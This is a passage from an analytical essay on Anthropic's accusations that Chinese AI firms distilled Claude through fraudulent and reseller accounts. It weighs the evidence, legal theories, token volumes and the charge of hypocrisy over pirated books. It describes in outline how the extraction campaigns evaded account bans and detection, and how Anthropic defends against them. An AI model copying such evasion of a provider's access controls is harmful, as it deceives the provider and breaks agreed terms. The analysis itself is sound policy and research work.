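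MiniMax had a strong financial reason to be careful about what it said. It announced in an exchange filing of 10 July, *根據一般授權配售35,600,000股新A類股份* (2026), that it would raise about HK$9.5 billion from new shares and HK$6.5 billion from convertible bonds. Large American institutions were among the permitted buyers. A company that makes a false statement about how it trained its models could face claims from investors, so its lawyers would probably advise against any denial it could not prove, even if they believed the accusation was wrong.

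### Fundraising and usage figures

Some Chinese business media reported sales figures in place of a reply from the companies. Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* noted that Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded, "seemingly preferring to let data and results speak for themselves".

Moonshot had told reporters that it was about to close a funding round of more than $700 million, little more than a month after raising $500 million. Its Kimi K2.5 model had earned more in its first 20 days than the company had in all of 2025. MiniMax's M2.5 had become the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, where it processed 3.07 trillion tokens in a week. Deep News also reported that M2.5 cost a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 80.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing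 real software, against 80.8 per cent for Opus.

Those figures suggest that the accusation was not hurting business, but they don't show whether MiniMax distilled Claude. Customers on OpenRouter choose a model for its answers and its price, and they can't see its training data. One would expect a cheap model that nearly matches Claude at programming if MiniMax had successfully distilled Claude's programming skills, as Anthropic alleged, but also if it simply had good engineers. The funding doesn't settle the question either, because investors may back a company that distills if they think it will make money.

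### Whether outsiders can check the attribution

Deep News also complained that the allegations "remain unsubstantiated claims from Anthropic alone". This was largely fair as a description of what the public could see in February. Besides its totals and descriptions, Anthropic published only one sample prompt, an approximation of those it had seen, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic conceded that such a prompt may look harmless on its own, and said the sign of distillation was its repetition. Outsiders can't check for that repetition without seeing the requests.

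Linking the accounts to a particular company is harder than spotting the pattern. Anthropic says that the companies reached Claude through resellers, and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An IP address may therefore identify the reseller rather than its customer. The count for each company also depends on how well Anthropic separated that company's traffic from everyone else's. In September, Anthropic reported that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

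Metadata that leads to named researchers would be much better evidence, but Anthropic did not say what the metadata was. A match between the metadata and senior Moonshot staff might alone show only that some of them used Claude, perhaps for ordinary programming. Anthropic also needs the pattern of requests to show that the company was collecting training data.

Deep News also relayed an argument that the tracing methods lack legal standing because distillation transfers a model's capabilities and does not copy data. But whether distillation is lawful is a separate question from whether Anthropic identified the right companies.

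Anthropic has reasons to keep its logs private, since they may contain other customers' requests and publishing the signals it looks for would help resellers avoid detection. But it could publish more than it has. Its September report lists web domains, an IP address and the apps' software names for a network of fake dating apps, but has no such list for the distillation cases. The report says that MiniMax runs a reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax, but does not name the shell company. If it did, journalists could search company registers for the owners. Anthropic could also show its records in confidence to an independent auditor. The Next Web noted in the summer that nobody had audited Anthropic's count for Moonshot.

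### What follows from the silence

A company's silence is evidence against it only if an innocent company would have been more likely to speak than a guilty one. If, to use invented numbers, 95 per cent of guilty companies and 80 per cent of innocent ones would say nothing in this position, silence should raise a reader's estimate that the accusation is true from 50 per cent to about 54. An innocent company did have several reasons to keep quiet in February, so the true effect is probably small.

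The companies had little to gain from a denial. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and Chinese business media were already taking the companies' side. A denial would have prolonged the story and invited Anthropic to release more evidence. Managers may also not have known whether the accusations were true. If an engineer or contractor had bought Claude's answers from a reseller, a sincere denial could have turned out to be false.

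A guilty company would have the same reasons for staying silent and some stronger ones. An admission could support a breach-of-contract claim or lead to American sanctions, and a false denial would be risky while Anthropic held records the company had not seen. A company might also have used Claude's answers, seen nothing wrong with doing so, and had no wish to deny it.

Moonshot's conduct is the most suggestive of the three, though it is far from proof. DeepSeek often ignores reporters, and MiniMax had investors to think about. Moonshot was willing to discuss distillation when K3's originality was in question, but declined to comment on whether it had forwarded customers' requests to Claude. An innocent company would find it easier to deny forwarding requests than to deny a general charge of distillation, because it can check its own systems to see where requests go.

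Any future denial would need precise wording. Anthropic says in its September report that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. A company that did the same could truthfully say that it had never opened a fraudulent account. For its denial to be useful, the company would have to say that no employee, contractor or supplier had provided Claude's outputs for training, and name the models and dates covered. It could then let an auditor compare its dated training records with Anthropic's logs. Finding large numbers of Claude's answers in those records would settle the question of distillation, and payment records could show who had paid for the accounts. If the auditor had the complete training records and found none of Claude's answers, there would be strong reason to doubt Anthropic's attribution.

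## The argument that distillation is a normal technique

Many Chinese writers saw nothing wrong with training on Claude's answers, so proof that the companies had done it would not have ended the dispute. In February Deep News called distillation "inherently neutral" and a standard technique that OpenAI, Google and Meta also use. It complained that Anthropic treated distillation as theft only when Chinese companies used it.

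State media developed the argument in the spring, after a White House memo of 23 April accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *The fallout of US turning a technical term into a geopolitical weapon*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xu Ying (2026) called distillation "an expression of the norm". Xu Ying argued that engineers have always built on published results, so if learning from outputs is theft, much of modern science is too. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, likewise described distillation as a widely adopted way to compress models (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

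The word "attack" is weaker evidence of a political motive than these writers suggest. Computer scientists have written about "model extraction attacks" since at least 2016, and in their field "attack" can mean any attempt to get something from a system that its operator wants to withhold. Still, most newspaper readers will think of hacking, and Anthropic did not allege that anyone had broken into its computers.

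### Four practices with one name

Much of the disagreement comes from using "distillation" for four different practices:

- A developer compresses its own model. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute.
- A developer trains on another company's model with permission. OpenAI offers business customers tools for this. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, and had a legal way to do so, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.
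- A developer trains on another company's outputs although the terms of service forbid it.
- A developer does so through fraudulent accounts, perhaps to get round a ban on customers from its country.

Compression also differs technically from the other practices. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might use. After "the doctor picked up the", it might give "phone" 40 per cent, "chart" 30 per cent and "banana" almost nothing. In the original 2015 method, the student learns to match all of these probabilities, which carry much more information than the one word the teacher writes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with commercial models, because the companies don't reveal the necessary information.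 Customers who train on the text alone are using what Lambert calls synthetic data.

Xu Ying and Tian were therefore defending compression, which Anthropic had called legitimate. Anthropic objected to large-scale training on its outputs, in violation of its terms and through fraudulent accounts. Xu Ying's essay asks governments to distinguish "between routine practice and genuine risk" but does not mention the accounts, although how a company got access is an obvious first thing to consider when making that distinction.

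Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) comes closer to the real dispute by arguing that developers everywhere train on the outputs of more capable models, and that Americans call this theft only when Chinese companies do it. The paper reports Anthropic's allegation about fraudulent accounts but doesn't address it when defending the practice.

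American writers blur the practices as well. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. Unauthorised access can mean using false credentials or merely breaching a contract. By that definition, an American start-up that did exactly what Anthropic accuses MiniMax of would not be engaged in adversarial distillation. Chinese critics are right that nationality is a political criterion, though there may be good security reasons to treat a Chinese company differently. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, uses a better test, based on whether the developer had authorisation.

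Some of the largest American technology companies have also defended distillation. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), they called distillation essential and wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction. Nvidia has an interest in the matter because it sells chips to companies that distill. Even so, the letter supports the Chinese claim that the technique is normal, though it doesn't defend the fraudulent accounts.

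### Alpaca and Vicuna

Fudan cites two academic models from 2023 as its main Western precedents. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on about 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. A few weeks later, a group led from Berkeley made Vicuna from about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website.

OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and Stanford cited this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. Stanford did not need fraudulent accounts to build Alpaca, and whether it broke the terms depends on whether a research model counts as a competitor. Vicuna's makers did not need fraudulent accounts either, and their position is even less clear because they could download the conversations without being OpenAI customers.

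American researchers did openly train the two models on a commercial company's outputs, and hardly anyone called it an attack. Lambert adds that academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry died down later in 2024, and that no company had acted against any of the smaller builders. The charge of double standards therefore has some substance, because companies that enforce a rule only against rivals they fear seem to be using it more to compete than to uphold a principle.

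But a company can reasonably ignore a university and pursue a commercial rival, which is roughly the convention Toner described. To show that nationality explains the difference in treatment, Fudan would need to name an American competitor that collected millions of Claude's answers through false accounts without Anthropic complaining, and it names none. Its only American commercial example is Cursor's use of Kimi, a model that Moonshot had released for others to build on.

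The campaigns also differed in size, and on volume alone, DeepSeek's use of Claude looks much more like the academic precedent than MiniMax's does. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is about three times the number of examples used to train Alpaca, while its count for MiniMax is 250 times that number.

### Reverse engineering, copyright and contract

Deep News also relayed the view that distillation resembles lawful reverse engineering. American critics of the campaigns make the same comparison. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman imagine a restaurant owner who orders a rival's best dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe.

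American law is fairly favorable to that restaurant owner. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, but it includes misrepresentation. A rival who eats at the restaurant openly is thus in a better position than one who has been banned and sends in hundreds of people under false names. The comparison is a much better defense of learning from a model's answers than of the alleged way of getting them.

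It is also unclear whether the companies obtained a trade secret. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions, concede that treating capabilities extracted in this way as a trade secret would be "a novel interpretation". Claude's answers are hard to call secret because Anthropic sells them to any customer it accepts. Its reasoning traces could more plausibly qualify, because many American developers hide their models' reasoning from customers. If Moonshot tried to reconstruct those traces, as Anthropic alleges, a trade-secret claim against it would be stronger than one based on ordinary answers about code.

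Copyright gives Anthropic even less legal support. The US Copyright Office affirmed in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author and that writing a prompt does not make the resulting output copyrightable, TechInformed reported. Lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote two months later that an AI developer probably does not own copyright in its model's outputs, even if it can prove distillation. The State Department's Jacob Helberg therefore had a weak legal basis in July for calling Moonshot's alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Several AI experts replied on X that a model's output is not copyrighted, according to Shen.

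That leaves breach of contract as the main legal claim. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. China's commerce ministry went further in September, saying the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). But a contract claim does not require a legal definition of distillation. Anthropic would have to show that the defendant had accepted its terms and broken them.

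It is harder to identify the right defendant. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller accepted the terms, and Anthropic would need another argument to hold MiniMax responsible. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the resellers, since the Chinese developers may be out of reach. These difficulties help explain why Anthropic took its case to the public and to Washington, but they don't make the campaigns permissible. Although the Chinese argument works well against the word "theft", it is a poor answer to a complaint about broken terms and false accounts.

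### Whether Chinese progress is home-grown

Chinese writers also deny that distillation explains how good Chinese models have become. Writers at Fudan make the most specific case, arguing that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot transfer a network's design or the engineering that makes it cheap to run. They credit DeepSeek with important work on both.

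Two of their examples concern a model's attention mechanism. As a model processes a long document, it stores information about every earlier word. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention compresses that information to save memory. DeepSeek Sparse Attention saves computation by using only the earlier words most likely to matter. The third example, mixture of experts, divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Google researchers had applied that idea to language models by 2017, so DeepSeek's contribution was to refine it.

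This argument is good but limited. Claude's answers do not reveal how Anthropic built Claude, so DeepSeek could not have learned these designs from them. But the designs mostly explain why DeepSeek's models are efficient, not where their coding ability came from. Fudan's technical examples also come only from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, not from Moonshot or MiniMax, which together accounted for about 99 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count.

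Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) relies on academic recognition instead. The state newspaper cites a prize-winning DeepSeek paper on long texts. It also cites Lewis Tunstall, who refereed the R1 paper for *Nature* and judged that R1's reasoning methods did not depend on distilling OpenAI's models. The newspaper wrongly dates the *Nature* paper to September 2024, before DeepSeek had released R1. This mistake does not affect Tunstall's judgment, but that judgment covers R1's method and not its unpublished training data.

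In their September advisory, by contrast, the three US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also said that DeepSeek had used it since late 2024 to produce training data for R1, according to Caixin Global. Toner and the more careful American critics reject such a sweeping view. Toner told the Senate that Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that China only steals.

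### What the exchange counts amount to

Anthropic's figures become more useful once they are in tokens, though any conversion rests on an assumption about the length of the exchanges. Lambert's is 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. At 10,000, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 150,000 × 10,000, or 1.5 billion tokens. The same calculation for all three companies gives:

| Company | Exchanges | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
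|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. MiniMax's total is between 6 and 16 times that, while DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of it. Lambert concluded in Interconnects that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" their models' later training, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. He suspected that a small team at DeepSeek had been experimenting without most of the company knowing.

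Combining the three companies' totals hides this difference. CNAS writes that the tokens, even divided among the three, would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning data. An equal share of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that dataset, so "orders of magnitude" already overstates the gap. The actual shares were also unequal. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the R1 dataset, while MiniMax's is 20 to 50 times the dataset's size.

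The assumption of equal length could easily be wrong. When a model works through a long programming task, each request may repeat much of the earlier conversation, so the table may greatly overstate how much new text MiniMax obtained. DeepSeek partly used Claude to grade answers, and a grade can be valuable even if it is only a few words. But only a very large error would close a gap of nearly 90 to 1.

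A small dataset can also have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens from R1 to teach reasoning to Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against R1's 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude could have contained nearly as many tokens. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had less to gain from Claude than Qwen2.5 had from R1.

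The February figures therefore give little support to the claim that DeepSeek's progress depended on Claude, and more support to the same claim about MiniMax. They don't rule out that DeepSeek depended on Claude in later months. On Lambert's assumption, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July would total between 121 and 303 billion tokens.

### Measuring the benefit

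The volume of data is only a rough guide to how much a developer benefits, because the developer still has to use the data effectively. Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse. Experiments on small models show that the benefit can be large but depends on the task.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a Meta model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from commercial models. With solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1 per cent to about 54 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from Claude's working. On the harder MATH test, the model scored 16 per cent with Claude's solutions and 11 per cent with final answers alone. These results are for a tiny model that could barely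 do the tasks before training, and they don't show how much MiniMax gained.

Developers of advanced models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts rather than a teacher's answers. Lambert considers this the main reason distillation matters less than it once did. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the case more strongly, saying that other models' answers mostly give a student model a start and that the big improvements come afterwards. DeepSeek showed in its R1 research that a model could learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently.

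A start from distillation can still matter a good deal, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and a model that never solves a problem learns little from it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that distillation makes a model more likely to find at least one correct solution in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning can make those occasional successes more reliable. Because of the cost, the researchers tested this sequence only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude during a live training run to do the grading Anthropic described, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts.

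For larger models, Epoch AI guesses from what it calls patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of performance with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, now Z.ai, combined. If the estimate is right, distillation could narrow that gap considerably but not close it. That is a larger benefit than the Fudan paper allows, but it would still leave the Chinese companies with most of the work of building a good model.

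Nobody has directly measured how distillation affected the accused companies' models. CNAS estimates that a proper comparison, with and without the distilled data, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that outsiders have neither the models nor the data. It argues that distillation must have helped, because otherwise these firms would have made "a remarkable strategic error". This is reasonable evidence that the companies expected some benefit, but not that they expected a large one, since buying a model's answers is much cheaper than buying a large cluster of chips. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) sensibly concludes that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further.

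### Why independent companies might need Claude's answers

The Fudan paper attributes Chinese breakthroughs partly to "high-quality domestic training data". But Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of China's leading AI developers, including the three that Anthropic accused, writes in the newsletter Interconnected that China has no developed industry to supply AI companies with expert data. American firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay programmers, consultants and other specialists to solve problems or judge answers, and sell the results to AI developers. One Chinese team told Xu's group that it had tried local suppliers and found their work too poor to use.

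According to this account, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax turned to Claude because they are independent companies that were short of good data. Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent can get data from their other businesses, as Google can from YouTube. Xu expected that cutting off distillation would set some independent developers back only temporarily, because China could build a data industry much more easily than advanced chipmaking machines. The Zyphra researcher agrees that China has plenty of experts who could do the work.

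Later accusations, if true, weaken Xu's distinction between independent companies and big technology companies. Xu argued that Anthropic would have named the big companies by then if it had caught them. Anthropic has since attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba, according to SCSP, well above the February total for all three independent companies. In September it also accused Xiaomi, Caixin reported.

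A narrower version of Xu's explanation could still be right. Plentiful records of online shopping or phone use may not teach a model to repair software over many steps, and Anthropic says that software engineering was among the skills Alibaba was after. ByteDance seems to fit the original version better, since it has a lot of data and forbids distillation. But *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a different reason for the ban. It argues that years of American pressure over TikTok taught ByteDance how quickly Washington can turn a commercial dispute into a national security case.

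## The charge that Anthropic is a "thief crying thief"

Chinese media also accused Anthropic of building Claude on other people's work without asking them. They used the idiom 贼喊捉贼, literally "the thief shouts 'catch the thief'", which describes someone who accuses others of an offence he has committed himself, often to draw attention away from it.

*China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, reports that the phrase "thief crying thief" came up repeatedly after Anthropic's post. It cites Guanxin, a column on the Chinese news and commentary site Guancha, which argued that Anthropic had trained its models on data scraped from the internet without authorisation, then presented Chinese companies' distillation as a foreign attack requiring government intervention. ChinaTalk doesn't quote Guanxin using the phrase. Deep News used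 it on 24 February, but its main example was pirated books. Searches found only English versions of the Guanxin and Deep News pieces, so their original Chinese wording is uncertain.

### Elon Musk's posts

Deep News relied heavily on Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic. It said in its headline that Musk called Anthropic a "thief crying stop thief", but none of the Musk posts it quotes contains the idiom. On 23 February Musk wrote on X that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid "multi-billion dollar settlements", according to Business Today (2026). He also asked how the Chinese companies dared to "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders", a joke that Fudan University repeated in its May paper.

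Musk exaggerated the settlement behind his charge, which was for $1.5 billion and concerned books, not code. Digital Watch's *Anthropic faces data theft claims from Musk* noted that nobody had officially confirmed his figures. Deep News repeated Musk's "billions" without comment, though it gave the correct amount further down.

Musk's own company, xAI, had a similar record. When an X user told him that the data behind xAI's model, Grok, was stolen too, he agreed but said xAI was not as smug and hypocritical about it as Anthropic. The exchange appears in *又双标？Anthropic指责阿里巴巴蒸馏其AI* (2026), a June article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 whose headline begins "Double standard again?" Musk later testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, Semafor reported.

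American journalists mocked Anthropic in the same way, so the charge was neither unique to China nor a government talking point. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* used the line "They robbed the robbers", and Lichtenberg wrote of an "uncomfortable symmetry".

But these jokes about robbing a robber imply that the accused companies also stole. The Chinese idiom does not, because a thief who shouts "catch the thief" may be pointing at an innocent passer-by. Deep News quoted Musk's joke, which assumes the companies were guilty, even though the rest of its article called distillation neutral and Anthropic's evidence unsubstantiated.

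### The pirated books

The facts about the books are damaging to Anthropic. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company for copyright infringement. In his ruling of 23 June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the company had obtained the books. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.

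Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept them. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages.

The judge held that training Claude on the books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. One reason was that the models learned from the books to write new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. He also allowed the scanning of purchased books as fair use, but held that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. The authors' claims over the pirated copies were headed for trial, according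 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025).

Anthropic agreed to settle instead, and Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Deep News's statement in February that Anthropic "was forced to pay" was premature, because the settlement did not receive final approval until 20 July 2026. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge who approved the settlement rejected arguments that it was too small. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

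Deep News also left out the half of the ruling that Anthropic won. Fudan's paper mentioned it, but said only that training on lawfully acquired books "might" be fair use.

### Whether the companies did the same thing

Put formally, the argument runs:

1. Anthropic took other people's work without permission.
2. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did the same to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's complaint is therefore void.

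The claim about Anthropic is true of the pirated books. Guanxin's version, about scraping (using software to copy text from websites automatically), is harder to establish, and Alsup did not rule on it. Other plaintiffs have sued Anthropic over its data. The Free Press Journal's *You've Stolen Data Too* mentions music publishers, and Lichtenberg mentions a case about scraping the discussion site Reddit. Reddit filed it in June 2025, accusing Anthropic of collecting users' posts in breach of its terms. If Reddit is right, that scraping is a closer parallel to Anthropic's own complaint than the pirated books are.

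The claim that the Chinese companies did "the same" is only partly true, because the three practices differ in several ways:

| | Scraping websites | Downloading pirated books | Distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the taker pay? | Usually not | No | Probably, at least in part |
| Did it need a false identity? | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Is the material under copyright? | Often | Yes | Probably not |
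| Main legal complaint | Copyright or contract | Copyright | Contract |

The best point in the Chinese companies' favour is that somebody presumably paid for at least some of the answers, since Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods. Anthropic did not say how much was paid, and some fraudulent accounts used its programmes for universities, security researchers and start-ups, where access may have been cheaper or free.

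Yu Dawei, a Chinese science and technology journalist, wrote in a June column for Caixin that a breach of contract is still a breach even if the customer has paid. He warned that the AI industry would have no future if everyone assumed that paying for access gave them the right to distil without limit.

Copyright law also favours the Chinese companies. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to a student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and later builds a course from them, whereas book piracy copies the whole work. But the lectures in this analogy are public, and Anthropic had banned these companies from using its models.

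Alsup wrote in his ruling that authors cannot stop anyone from learning from their books, although a reader may have to pay for a copy. If the same principle applied to Claude's answers, the Chinese companies, like Anthropic with novels, would be at fault for how they got the text, not for learning from it.

Alsup noted that Anthropic could have managed without the authors' books if it had spent more on things like staff writers and engineers. Anthropic objects to distillation on similar grounds, saying it lets competitors acquire abilities for a fraction of what they would cost to develop.

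Another difference counts against the Chinese companies. Alsup contrasted Anthropic's training with an earlier case in which a company had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a rival tool for finding court opinions. The judge in that case did not consider the use transformative, meaning that its purpose was not new enough. If Anthropic is right, MiniMax was using Claude to build a competitor to Claude. This may matter more ethically than legally, since the question of fair use arises only if the copied material is under copyright. Authors may also find the contrast unconvincing because, as Alsup acknowledged, Claude can help other people write books that compete with theirs.

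### What an accuser's guilt changes

Even if Anthropic had done the same thing it accuses the Chinese companies of, its accusation could still be true. Whether MiniMax trained on answers obtained through fraudulent accounts depends on what its staff and resellers did, not on what Anthropic downloaded in 2021. If an accuser's own guilt voided an accusation, Chinese media could not rely on Musk's accusations either.

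Past conduct can still affect how far to trust an accuser whose evidence is private. Alsup complained that Anthropic had "resisted putting into the record" which books it had copied for training. It had also taken back a spreadsheet it had given the authors' lawyers. That is a fair reason to ask Anthropic for more than a description of its logs, but not to suspect that the company invented the campaigns. Companies often resist handing over documents in lawsuits, and three US agencies later made similar accusations.

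Hypocrisy damages Anthropic's moral standing more than its legal position. A company that knowingly pirated millions of books is badly placed to express outrage at another company's shortcut, but it keeps its contractual rights. American judges can refuse some remedies, such as an injunction, to a claimant with "unclean hands", meaning one who has acted wrongly in the same matter. MiniMax could argue that Claude owes some of its ability to pirated books, but this would probably fail because the piracy had no direct connection with the fraudulent accounts.

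Anthropic can also point out that it had agreed to pay the authors five months before it accused anyone of distillation, and that none of the three Chinese companies is known to have offered Anthropic anything. This helps its case only a little, because it settled after a judge had ruled against it on the pirated library and while it faced a trial.

Huxiu made the double-standard argument more broadly in September. It wrote that AI companies call training reasonable learning when they need material, but when they are strong, they say that nobody may learn from their outputs. In its view, the strong side rewrites the rules to suit itself. Deep News concluded that distillation was harmless, but Huxiu called it an unsettled question of technical ethics and said that Anthropic should not be the one to settle it.

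Anthropic's stated position is more consistent than Huxiu allows. In court, it defended training on other people's text, and its complaint in February was about how the Chinese companies got Claude's answers, not about distillation itself. A company can consistently hold that anyone may learn from a text if they obtain it honestly, but by that rule Anthropic was also wrong to build a library of pirated books.

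The demand for consistency is also awkward for Anthropic's critics. If Anthropic wronged authors and websites by ignoring their wishes, the Chinese companies need some excuse for ignoring Anthropic's. They could argue that authors deserve more protection than a rich company, or that a ban based on a customer's nationality deserves less respect than a copyright. Both arguments are worth debating, but neither is part of the "thief crying thief" charge.

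The double-standard charge is strongest on remedies. Authors had to sue Anthropic, and the case ended in a payment of about $3,000 a book. Anthropic responded to distillation by calling for coordinated government action and defending limits on chip sales to an entire country. It would justify the difference by saying that distillation endangers national security and book piracy does not.

### The security claim

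Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, repeats the warning about missing safeguards. The lawsuit has no bearing on whether that warning is true. It would be no more or less true if Anthropic had bought a licence for every book it used. Monash Lens also treats security as a question for public law and ownership as one for private law.

Critics of the security claim could make a stronger argument from another part of the October post, where Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. If so, the company can remove much of the danger by itself, and distillation becomes a weaker reason for restricting chips.

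### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Some Chinese writers and China's commerce ministry also say that American companies copy Chinese models. Fudan's example is Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor promoted the model as "frontier-level at coding" and published a report on its training. Developers then noticed the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in data that Cursor's service returned. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. His colleague Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

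Fudan presents Cursor's use of K2.5 as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model, but distillation uses only a model's answers. Cursor started with K2.5's parameters, which Moonshot had published, and trained them further. In one sense Cursor took much more, because it began with everything K2.5 had learned, but Moonshot had released the model so that others could do this.

Moonshot released K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. The modification requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its revenue was running at over $1 billion a year, so it was probably well above the revenue limit when it launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi.

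That could have been a breach of the licence, reasonably comparable to the breach of Anthropic's terms, but Moonshot did not treat it as one. Its Kimi account on X congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using K2.5 through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor can fairly be criticised for not giving credit, but it had permission and did not need fraudulent accounts.

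IT之家 raised a different suspicion, that Anthropic had itself trained on Chinese models' outputs. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, users on several platforms reported that the model sometimes identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen or as DeepSeek. These reports are weak evidence of such training, because the web is full of chatbot-written text and a model can pick up another model's name from it even if its developer never queried that model. For the same reason, a Chinese model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs.

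## How Chinese commentators read Anthropic's motives and methods

Chinese commentators also debated why Anthropic had published its accusation and what its tracing of individual researchers meant for other Claude users. Much of this debate reached English readers through ChinaTalk's round-up of Chinese commentary, written shortly after President Trump's 27 February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology.

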